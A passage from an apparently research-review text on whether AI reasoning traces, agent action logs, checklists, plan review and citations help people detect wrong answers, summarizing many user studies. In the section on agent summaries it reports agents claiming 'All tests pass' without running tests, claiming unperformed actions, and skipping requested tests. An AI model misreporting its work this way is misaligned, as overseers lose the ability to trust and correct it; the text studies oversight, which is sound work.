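The last column shows false trust, Palod and colleagues' main measure, which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They write in their introduction that reasoning and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their own figures the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. In a footnote, they attribute this result to the participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups' knowledge was just as limited.

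False trust and the share of accepted answers that are wrong can move in opposite directions. People who saw the full reasoning accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, but many more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". This fairly describes the one-sided explanation, which raised acceptance of wrong answers from about 53% to 58%, but it fits the full reasoning much less well. Participants accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 8 percentage points when they saw the answer alone, and by 21 points when they also saw either the full reasoning or arguments for and against. Their judgments were correct 60.4% of the time with both displays, but they were more willing to accept answers after reading the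 full reasoning.

Showing users arguments for and against an answer, instead of the full reasoning, lowered their acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about 8 percentage points. When half of the answers are wrong, this means users reject one more right answer for each additional error they catch. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, the same percentages would mean 19 more right answers rejected for each additional error caught. People would presumably accept more answers from such an agent, so the percentages would not carry over exactly, but an experiment in which half of the answers are wrong makes a display that encourages caution look better than it would be in ordinary use.

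### What the significance tests cover

Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgments, so the differences need testing. Palod and colleagues fitted statistical models that allow for differences between people and between problems. Every test compares the display of arguments for and against with one of the other displays. None compares the reasoning, the summary or the one-sided explanation with the answer alone, which is the comparison that the claim about increased false trust depends on.

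Two of the tests on people's judgments gave a *p* below the usual threshold of 0.05, where *p* now stands for the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the displays were equally good. Participants judged more answers correctly with arguments for and against than with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than with the one-sided explanation (*p* = 0.017). A common correction for making four comparisons on each outcome would lower the threshold to 0.0125, and neither result would meet it. In a simpler calculation in the same appendix, the gain in correct judgments over the answer alone is 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Showing arguments for and against is promising, but this experiment cannot establish that it works.

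The largest difference from the answer-only group was that people shown the full reasoning accepted right answers more often, by about 15 percentage points. A rough comparison of the two percentages gives *p* of about 0.03, without allowing for each person having judged several answers. If the experiment shows any effect of visible reasoning, it is that people accepted more right answers, not that they rejected fewer wrong ones.

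### What the arguments against an answer contained

Showing people arguments for and against an answer didn't make them reject more answers than showing the answer alone. Both groups accepted 57.3% of the answers they saw, but the group that saw the arguments was somewhat better at choosing which ones to accept.

The arguments were often weak. One problem asks for the value of an integral, and R1 answered it correctly. The argument against its answer lists mistakes that a person could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half or getting the sign of an intermediate result wrong, but it identifies no mistake in R1's solution. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell this list from a real objection. Because the model has to write something against every answer, the existence of an objection is no evidence that the answer is wrong.

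This may be a particular problem for people who know the subject. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, 80% of judgments were correct with the answer alone and 61.5% with arguments for and against. Among those who thought they might solve the problem given more time, 47.4% were correct with the answer alone and 64.0% with arguments for and against. Those who couldn't solve it did best with the full reasoning, at 58.9%, compared with 56.7% with arguments for and against. These groups are small, and few people said they knew the answer immediately, so the pattern is only weak evidence.

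Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided explanation was rated helpful most often, in 83% of responses, although another model had written it afterwards and it had no connection with how R1 worked. R1's actual reasoning was rated helpful least often, in 56.5%. When people found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. The one-sided explanation also led people to accept the most wrong answers, so a company that chose the explanation its customers rated most helpful would have increased this kind of error.

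### Long reasoning and short summaries

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 559 people had to solve ten LSAT-style problems themselves with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's answers, another saw each answer with a summary of the AI's reasoning, and the third saw the full reasoning and then had to press a button to see the answer. The AI got five of the ten problems right. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that seeing either the summary or the full reasoning would improve people's scores.

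| | Answer alone | Summary and answer | Full reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The summary made no measurable difference to the scores, but people trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use. This is the cleaner of the two comparisons, because both groups used GPT-5. The third group used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI doesn't reveal GPT-5's full reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but participants could also ask the model further questions, and the smaller one may have given worse replies. Participants also had to press a button to see its answers, and some may not have done so. The lower score in that group could come from the long reasoning, the weaker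 model, the button, or a mix of these.

All three groups were overconfident, and people's estimates of their scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores. After each problem, participants rated how sure they were of their answer from 0 to 100. Their average rating was only about 5 to 7 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with no reliable difference between groups. So the reasoning did not help people notice which of their answers were doubtful, which users need to know when deciding what to check.

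The button was meant to make people form their own view before seeing the AI's. The design is similar to that of Buçinca and colleagues, but participants in their experiment had nothing from the AI to read while they decided. People using the button first had to read several paragraphs of the AI's reasoning, which usually makes the answer obvious. Fernandes and colleagues now recommend asking for the user's own reasoning before showing the AI's reasoning or answer, though they did not test that order.

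Most readers find raw reasoning hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, a 2025 paper with four user studies, participants rated summaries and after-the-fact explanations of R1's reasoning as easier to understand than the reasoning itself. The results of Fernandes and colleagues suggest that making reasoning easier to understand does not by itself lead to better decisions.

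### Missing steps and confident wording

Readers can find an error in a piece of reasoning only if the error leaves a visible sign there. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors to measure how visible different kinds are. They showed each of 800 people one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The reasoning either was sound or contained a missing step, a contradiction, or an invented detail. Participants then answered whether it contained a factual or logical error.

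Participants noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. They reported an error in 15.5% of the sound texts. People who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while those who noticed one rated it at 1.99. This is only a correlation, and people who already trusted the system may have read less carefully.

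Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning of six AI models when no errors had been planted. Models had trouble spotting them too. A model told to look for errors in general found 31% of the missing steps. When told to look specifically for missing steps, it found 90%, but it also flagged half of the sound texts.

The guessed youth price in the aquarium run would probably look like a missing step. If the agent writes "youth ticket: $25" and carries on, the text is consistent, and the reader has to notice that the agent cites no page for the price. A contradiction, such as writing $25 and later using $35.07, would be much easier to catch.

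Park and colleagues also varied the tone. People reported an error 50% of the time when the wording was hedged, with words such as "might" and "possibly", and 41% of the time when it was confident, with phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Trust and agreement with the verdict hardly changed, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect. These averages appear to include the sound texts, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors. Moral verdicts are also a special case, because readers have their own opinions and nobody can look up the right answer.

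Tone also had an effect on factual questions. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), 68 people verified factual claims with the help of an AI's reasoning. Expressions of certainty in the reasoning increased both their trust and their confidence in their decisions. Correct reasoning did too, as a designer would want, but a model can add expressions of certainty to any text without improving the reasoning.

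Layout can also mislead. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people compare six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem broken into smaller questions. Some texts contained a single error, which participants were asked to find. They preferred the plans and the smaller questions but were better at finding errors in the plain steps. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms and often had high trust but little willingness to verify the answer.

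Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would prefer that companies stop presenting reasoning to users as an explanation. Phrases such as "I initially assumed" and "on reconsidering" resemble a person thinking aloud, and they argue that readers come to treat the system as a thinker. That alone wouldn't make readers defer to it, since they wouldn't trust just anyone to work out a drug dose. But if they also believe that AI knows more than they do, the reasoning makes it seem like an expert they should obey. Lack and colleagues contrast this with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. Its owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction by seeing whether the machine stops on time, whereas chatbot users often never find out whether an answer was right.

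This is an argument, not an experiment, and the evidence for removing reasoning altogether is weak. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw the full reasoning told right answers from wrong ones at least as well as those who saw only the answer. The argument gives better grounds for not calling the reasoning an explanation than for hiding it.

### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

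The same explanation can help a person who trusts an AI too little and harm one who trusts it too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore decided what to show people based on how much they trusted the AI. Lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, both in series of 30 problems. Participants first chose an answer, then saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could change their minds. Afterwards they learned who had been right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

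Trust affected how doctors treated the AI's next answer. When they had first chosen a different diagnosis from the AI's, they switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected correct AI diagnoses 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive version of the assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. When trust was low, the supporting reasons cut wrongful rejections by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was high, the reasons for doubt cut overreliance by 10% to 23%. Final decisions became more accurate in both cases. Always showing supporting reasons worked less well, and it made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

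Part of the benefit may have come from waiting. When a supporting explanation appeared, participants had to wait 15 seconds before they could make a final choice. In a separate test, Srinivasan and Thomason used a 10-second pause with no explanation when trust was high, and this also reduced overreliance. When trust was low, people saw a message before the AI's answer saying that it was thinking, and this made no difference. A delay seems to help when people have something to reconsider, but not when they are only waiting for the AI.

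Ordinary products lack some of the information this design needs. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, so they could adjust their trust to the AI's performance. A parent who buys the wrong aquarium pass may never find out. Participants also had to rate their trust after each problem, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not predict it well enough from how people used the assistant. The groups were small, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors for each version. Srinivasan and Thomason report similar results with a real language model in place of the simulated assistant, but that test still required the trust ratings.

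### When an explanation helps

In all the experiments with good results, the explanation gave people something that differed between right and wrong answers and took no more effort to check than they were willing to make. A route through a maze, for example, either reaches the exit or runs into a wall, and following it with a finger is easier than solving the maze. A model can write an equally good one-sided argument for a right or wrong exam answer, so such an argument makes people more likely to accept the answer without helping them judge whether it is right.

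Full reasoning falls somewhere in between. It sometimes contains a visible contradiction, and readers who reject an answer because they find the reasoning unconvincing are usually right. But finding the weak spot in several paragraphs of mathematics can take as much work as solving the problem, so most people will either accept the answer or ignore the reasoning. This also explains why a summary can raise trust without changing decisions. It makes the reasoning easier to read, but it may leave out the contradiction that would have revealed the error.

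The user's own knowledge also explains part of the difference. Srinivasan and Thomason had people decide on every problem before seeing the AI's answer, which gave them something to compare it with. When people see the AI's reasoning first, it can displace what they know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes this risk. In the aquarium example, the parent knows that the family lives in Tacoma, and the agent doesn't. Reading a page of sensible reasoning about ticket prices can keep the parent from thinking of that fact, which would correct the answer.

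An explanation may also help with one kind of error and not with another. Suppose the agent shows its calculation:

4 × (2 × $46.77 + $25) − $249 = $225.16.

Anyone with a calculator can check this in half a minute, so for mistakes in arithmetic *d* is close to 1 and *c* is tiny. For the guessed price, *d* is close to 0, because the formula looks the same whether the $25 came from the aquarium's website or was made up. The parent may well check the sum, find it correct, and become surer of a wrong answer. To catch the guess, the parent has to know where the number came from. That may be one reason Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers while explanations increased it.

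## Lists of the agent's actions

A parent who wonders where the $25 youth ticket price came from can open the trace. The agent looked for a youth price, found none and used an estimate. The parent's chance of finding those steps in the trace depends largely on how much detail the interface shows.

### How an interface builds a trace

Magentic-UI adds a line of text for each action, such as opening a page or clicking a button, under the relevant step of the plan. The user can collapse these lines into a summary of the group. A second panel shows the browser live and keeps screenshots taken at regular intervals. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The trace ends with a "Final Answer" summary.

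An imagined version of the ticket-price step shows what each layer would tell the parent.

| Layer | What the parent would see | The guessed youth price |
|---|---|---|
| Plan step | "Find the day price for each family member" | Not made yet |
| Single actions | Ten lines about opening, scrolling and clicking | Mentioned in one line |
| Summary of the group | "Found day prices for two adults and one youth" | Gone |
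| Screenshot | The ticket page, with the residents' box unticked | Visible only as a missing price |

The full list of actions contains the guess, but few people will read that far. The median run in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* had 53 recorded events, which would take almost four and a half minutes to read at five seconds each. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the reasoning their agents displayed because it took too much time or attention. One said that following it closely made a user "more of a maintainer of AI". A summary is shorter, but it may leave out the line about the guess, which may look no more important than the nine lines around it.

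### What agents leave out of their summaries

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* measured how much of a programming agent's work appears in its final report, using data from 5,851 real sessions. In a typical session, the agent took 59 actions and made four statements about them in its report. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions. This share is low mostly because the reports were short and the study matched each statement to at most one action. Four statements could therefore cover no more than 7% of 59 actions, even if one of them accurately summarized twenty edits.

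The study also compared each report with the plan the agent had announced. Agents dropped 28% of their planned steps on average. When an agent kept to its plan, its report resembled the log more closely than the plan. The further the agent strayed, the more its report resembled the plan. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands, so it can't establish that particular statements were false. But it suggests that readers shouldn't be reassured when a summary matches the plan, because the agent wrote both and may have done something different.

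A manual check of some reports found clear cases of claims that the agents' actions did not support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no command to do so.

### What people missed in the ordinary trace

In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington published three studies of how well people find errors in Magentic-UI's traces. In the first, twelve people ran three tasks at the same time, since users of a slow agent will probably do something else while it works. Among runs that avoided technical problems and the time limit, 10 of 12 aquarium attempts, 5 of 10 searches for tuna appetizers and 1 of 9 pizza orders ended with the wrong result.

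The one failed pizza order shows a limit of reading the trace. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Because the log was wrong, the participant could find the error only by looking at the cart.

Most of the wrong recipe lists had a different cause. The agent could see the heading of the site's appetizer section but didn't scroll down to the recipes under it. A list of actions doesn't show this omission because it includes only what the agent did.

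In the aquarium task, three of the six people whose agent guessed the youth price noticed the guess, but none of them got the right total. Two participants found out that the agent had assumed they were out-of-state visitors, one because Magentic-UI flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent didn't provide them.

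Several participants looked at the final answer first and opened the trace only if something seemed off. This habit can catch an absurd result but can miss a plausible one, such as a saving of $225. The participants were technology workers who already knew how agents work, so the general public might well notice less. The study counted wrong results but not how often participants accepted them, so it gives no detection rate.

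### Flowchart, cited text or checklist

The second study did measure detection. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays of finished runs by hand and showed them to twelve people, eight of them from the first study. The flowchart had a box for each main action, with arrows between the boxes. The cited text justified the answer in a few sentences, with underlined phrases that opened highlighted screenshots. The checklist listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made. For a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the search covered Fridays. For a museum membership, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests.

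Participants judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each display, and could still open the full trace. The counts and intervals below are calculated from the published percentages, assuming that every judgment was independent.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Rough 95% interval | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 22% to 59% | 11 of 12 | 427 seconds |
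| Cited text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 33% to 71% | 10 of 12 | 294 seconds |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 45% to 81% | 12 of 12 | 542 seconds |

People using the checklist also accepted every right answer, so it did not simply make them suspicious. But its 26-point lead over the flowchart has an interval of roughly −2 to 54 points. Each display also had its own three questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. People spent the longest on the checklist and went back to the full trace eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited text. That extra work may account for some of the additional errors they caught.

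Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what they needed. On average, they liked the full trace least of the four displays. But it came first when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, even though people had missed a lot in it during the first study.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often gave the agent's process as their reason. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought the process looked reasonable because "I could follow a similar process as it did".

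The trouble is that right and wrong runs often follow the same process. In the aquarium run, the plan is sound and every step has a purpose, but one number is a guess. By Bayes' rule, seeing a reasonable process changes the odds that an answer is right as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × *P*(looks reasonable | right) / *P*(looks reasonable | wrong).

Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95% of right runs and 80% of wrong ones. Seeing a process that looks reasonable then raises the chance that the answer is right from 60% to only 64%, while seeing one that looks strange lowers it to 27%. So an odd step should reduce a user's confidence in the answer much more than a sensible list of steps should increase it.

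A flowchart shows the agent's run at the level of detail where right and wrong runs look most alike. One participant said it could not reveal an error "unless there is like a step where the overall assumption is incorrect". People also seem to treat a match with their own method as confirmation, even when they haven't carried out that method themselves. For example, someone who would have looked up the same three prices but hasn't done so has no independent figure to compare with the agent's.

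Evidence can also give users false confidence. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they saw a screenshot for every criterion they could think of, and some did not open all of the screenshots. Participants also used the process to catch errors, so hiding it would not have solved this problem. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the question required. Others felt lost when the checklist separated facts from the steps that produced them.

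### A checklist linked to the trace

In the third study, whose accuracy and confidence figures appear earlier, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the checklist and the full trace on one screen. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled the trace to the relevant screenshot and line of text. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Each participant, again from a large technology firm, judged four answers produced with GPT-5 in this redesigned trace and four in the ordinary one.

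| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned trace | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when an error was caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in all judgments, 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

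The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The interval for accuracy includes both a large improvement and a moderate decline, so the study does not rule out that the redesign helps with finding errors. The 41 seconds saved on each caught error could also be due to chance. Only the rise in confidence in missed errors has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does, with 11 missed errors for each design.

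If that rise is real, the redesign made people's confidence a worse guide to which answers needed checking. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points more confident in the right answers they accepted than in the wrong ones, but with the redesigned trace they were 0.1 points less confident in the right ones.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have been the cause, though they did not test this. The researchers had set the marks by hand to match what the agent wrote in the trace, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. The checklist repeated the agent's mistake in a more convincing form. One participant said it seemed "100% confident". In a real product, a model would have to write the checklist, and it would add its own mistakes.

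Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check. Nine of the twelve verified things like arithmetic, and people often missed an error elsewhere in the same answer. They could use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the designs. Several said they would not go to that trouble in daily life, so they probably caught a larger share of errors than they would outside the study.

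### Traces with several levels of detail

If full lists are too long and summaries hide too much, an interface can let users move between them. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI system that reads a data-analysis agent's log during the run and rewrites each stage at five levels of detail. The first level is a title, such as "Feature Engineering". The second adds a plain-language summary, the third lists the sub-steps, the fourth gives details such as files and settings, and the fifth contains the code and its output. Users choose a level with a slider. MUSE also attaches warnings to suspicious stages and can suggest a repair.

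Chen and colleagues compared MUSE with the raw log and with a version of an earlier system that has three layers of summaries. Sheng, Lin and colleagues had reported in *DiLLS* (2026) that this system helped developers find and understand failures. DiLLS analyses runs that have already failed, so its users know there is a failure to find. In the new comparison, five people used each interface for two tasks, such as predicting delivery times, with 30 minutes per task.

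| | Raw log | Version of DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done properly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Confidence in the result | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

Users' confidence had little to do with their success. People using the version of DiLLS did as well as those using MUSE but were far less sure of their results. They were even less sure than the people reading raw logs, who failed half of their tasks.

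The success rates may reflect speed more than the ability to find errors, because all seven failed tasks lasted the full 30 minutes. Two people account for four of the five failures with the raw log. Both summary interfaces showed automatic warnings, which the raw log lacked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the warnings.

MUSE's clearest advantage was in repairs. Both tools flagged problems, but MUSE users fixed 2.8 of them on average, against 0.8 for users of the version of DiLLS, who had to find the relevant code and write the correction themselves. More than half of the warnings concerned the agent's unchecked assumptions about what the data meant, but users rarely acted on these. They acted more often on warnings about method that came with an obvious fix.

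Other redesigned traces have made people faster without clearly improving their judgment. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done. With a new interface, they were 59 seconds faster at working out how the agent had spent its time and 74 seconds faster at identifying its output files. But they were looking up facts on request, which is easier than noticing an error that nobody has mentioned.

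Zhang and colleagues directly tested how well 14 people could correct wrong answers. Their interface showed only the web pages that mattered to the answer, as they were when the agent used them. Participants corrected 19 of 28 wrong answers with this interface and 17 of 28 with source links and an ordinary trace, a difference that could easily be chance. For tasks that people got right, the average time fell from 168 to 130 seconds. With the ordinary trace, some participants copied the agent's steps into their own browser one by one, which is slow but shows the page itself rather than the agent's description of it.

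### Reviewing the plan before the run

Another approach is to show people less, but earlier, by giving them a plan before the agent acts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with developers, describes planning with the agent as one way they keep control, alongside setting limits in advance, watching the run and reviewing the result. A plan is short, and a mistake found in it is easy to fix. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later tool call, such as the guessed youth price.

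*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the largest experiment on plan review. It gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the agent's plan and the rest could not. About half of each group checked every action during the run. The agent used GPT-3.5, a very old model by late 2026, and worked in a simulation, so no real money was at stake.

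Three of the six plans were flawed. Between 73% and 97% of the people in each group trusted each of those plans, and being able to edit them made no reliable difference. The danger is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because He and colleagues counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The flawed plan for the credit card bill still led to a correct result 78% of the time when no user intervened.

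Users' edits also lowered the average quality of the other three plans, which were already correct, from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Review helped with the currency task, where the plan combined two trades in one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left out the second trade. Participants had learned about this kind of flaw in a tutorial, and when they could edit the plan, the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%.

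For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, an error that reviewing the plan could not catch. Without checks during the run, 6% of attempts succeeded when people could not edit the plan and 3% when they could. When people checked each action, 22% to 23% succeeded.

People review an agent's work more thoroughly with newer agents and a better display, though not clearly more accurately. In *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), 16 developers reviewed plans for changes to a bookmark manager, once in the agent's normal chat and once in a structured document. The document marked assumptions and decisions and listed tests the finished work had to pass, and developers could comment on each part. They spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising a plan in the document and 8.2 minutes in the chat.

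With the document, the developers used some of that time to correct or add required behaviour (15 times, against 7 in the chat) and to ask for tests or other evidence (20 times, against 6). They also felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent proceed. Fifteen of the 16 said the document helped them better understand what the agent would do, but their scores on a short quiz of that understanding did not differ significantly between the document and the chat.

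Felder and colleagues then had the agents carry out all 32 approved plans. Every result passed the tests of the requested features, but so did 16 results produced without a plan, so the tests could not show any benefit from the review. The tests also missed at least one serious gap, where an agent stopped after the server part of the job and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

Felder and colleagues learned more by tracking the requests that developers had added to the plans. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests from the structured documents and 11 of 18 from the chat plans. The requests differed between the two groups, and the structured version also made the agent record evidence for each check, so the difference can't be attributed to the better review display alone. Six of the seven unfulfilled requests from the chat plans were for tests, final checks or delivery in stages.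 A developer who approved one of those plans would have had to check the record of the run to learn that the agent had skipped that part.

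## Citations and links to sources

A citation ties a statement in the answer to a source, usually through a small numbered link beside the sentence. A parent who doubts an agent's claim that a youth ticket costs $25 needs only the page the price came from, not the whole trace, so the citation should point to that page.

### How an answer gets its citations

An agent can cite sources as it writes, choosing among the pages it has read, or it can finish the answer first and then look for pages that match. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems of both types. Users can't tell from the screen which method was used, but when the search comes afterwards, a link leads at best to a page that agrees with the answer, which is not necessarily where the answer came from.

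Links also differ in precision. Some open a web page at the top, while those in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, can include the wording of a passage so that the browser jumps to it. Anthropic offers developers a service that returns the exact position of cited text in a document. Precise links save the reader from having to look for the passage, but the passage may still not support everything in the sentence that cites it.

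### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

| Statement | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Family membership costs $249 a year. | *Membership* | Yes |
| Children under four get in free. | *Plan Your Visit* and the ticket page | Yes, both |
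| A youth ticket costs $25. | Ticket page | No |
| A family pass would save about $225 over four visits. | None | No citation |

Two of the four statements have support, so

recall = 2/4 = 50%.

Three of the four citations support their statement, so

precision = 3/4 = 75%.

Neither precision nor recall measures whether the answer is true. If the agent deletes the bad citation, precision rises to 100%, although the $25 is still a guess. If it instead cites an old blog post that gives the youth price as $25, recall rises to 75% and precision to 100%, but the answer is still wrong.

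The last statement is a calculation, and no page contains its result. A checker that looks for each statement on a page will mark it as unsupported even if the arithmetic is correct.

Many studies leave uncited statements out of the count. In the example, that gives two supported statements out of three, or 67%. The same answer can score 50%, 67% or 75%, so published figures for "citation accuracy" are comparable only if the researchers counted the same things.

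### How often the cited pages support the answer

In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations of four AI search engines. They found that citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reported citation accuracy of 40% to 80% for AI search engines and research agents. Figures from 2026 cover a similar range, although the models have improved greatly since 2025.

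Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as research agents. Software split the agents' reports into sentences and fetched the pages they cited, and an AI judge decided whether each page supported the facts attributed to it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts attributed to them. A user who clicks a link and sees a relevant page has therefore learned little about whether the page supports the fact.

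The scoring was strict. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. If a sentence cited two pages and only one contained the fact, the other counted as a failure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes two other benchmarks with different results. On one, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On the other, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

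Citations also became less reliable when agents searched more. With a limit of two tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's facts and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, the figures were 17% and 58%, although nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up their sources as they gather more material. They did not test this, and longer runs may also produce more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

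Some of these errors arise only when an agent puts its report together. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors through three research systems in which several agents share the work. In the two systems with stronger models, the coordinating agent mostly erred by attaching the wrong citations, while agents at earlier stages more often made statements up.

Two large tests of Google's AI Overviews seem to disagree about how often the cited pages support what the overviews say. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages supported 89% of them. The pages did not mention another 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September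 2026. Of the cited statements they could check, they estimated that the cited pages supported 57% (95% interval 45% to 69%).

The gap is partly due to the questions. About half of Xu and colleagues' searches concerned sport, while Agnoli and colleagues used long medical questions written to test AI systems. The two teams also checked claims differently. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page its overview cited, typically eight, whereas Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement only with the pages attached to it. The second check is stricter, and it is the one a reader makes by clicking the link beside a sentence.

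Even the 57% estimate leaves out the 20.8% of all statements that were factual but had no citation. Citation recall counts these as unsupported, which lowers the estimate to about 40%. That figure excludes statements whose cited pages the software couldn't fully read.

A high rate for single claims can still leave most answers with a gap. The overviews that Xu and colleagues checked made about 13 claims each. If every claim had an independent 89% chance of support, the share of overviews with full support would be

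0.89¹³ ≈ 22%.

Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain AI Overviews, so the share of overviews with no unsupported claims should be higher than if those claims were spread evenly. Oumi, an AI company that makes a model for checking claims, found that about half of AI Overviews contained facts that their sources did not support, although roughly nine in ten overviews were accurate. Agnoli and colleagues also used Oumi's model, but found it stricter than human checkers, so they raised their estimate of the share of claims that were supported.

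Answers can become more accurate while their citations get worse. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but so did the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support, from 37% to 56%.

### How often people open the sources

Readers can spot an unsupported statement by opening its source, but few do. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages that had one, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

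PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports that Google called the study's methodology flawed and its searches unrepresentative. The comparison between the 8% and 15% click rates does mix different kinds of search, because Google decides when to show a summary. That problem doesn't affect the 1% figure, but an unrepresentative set of searches could.

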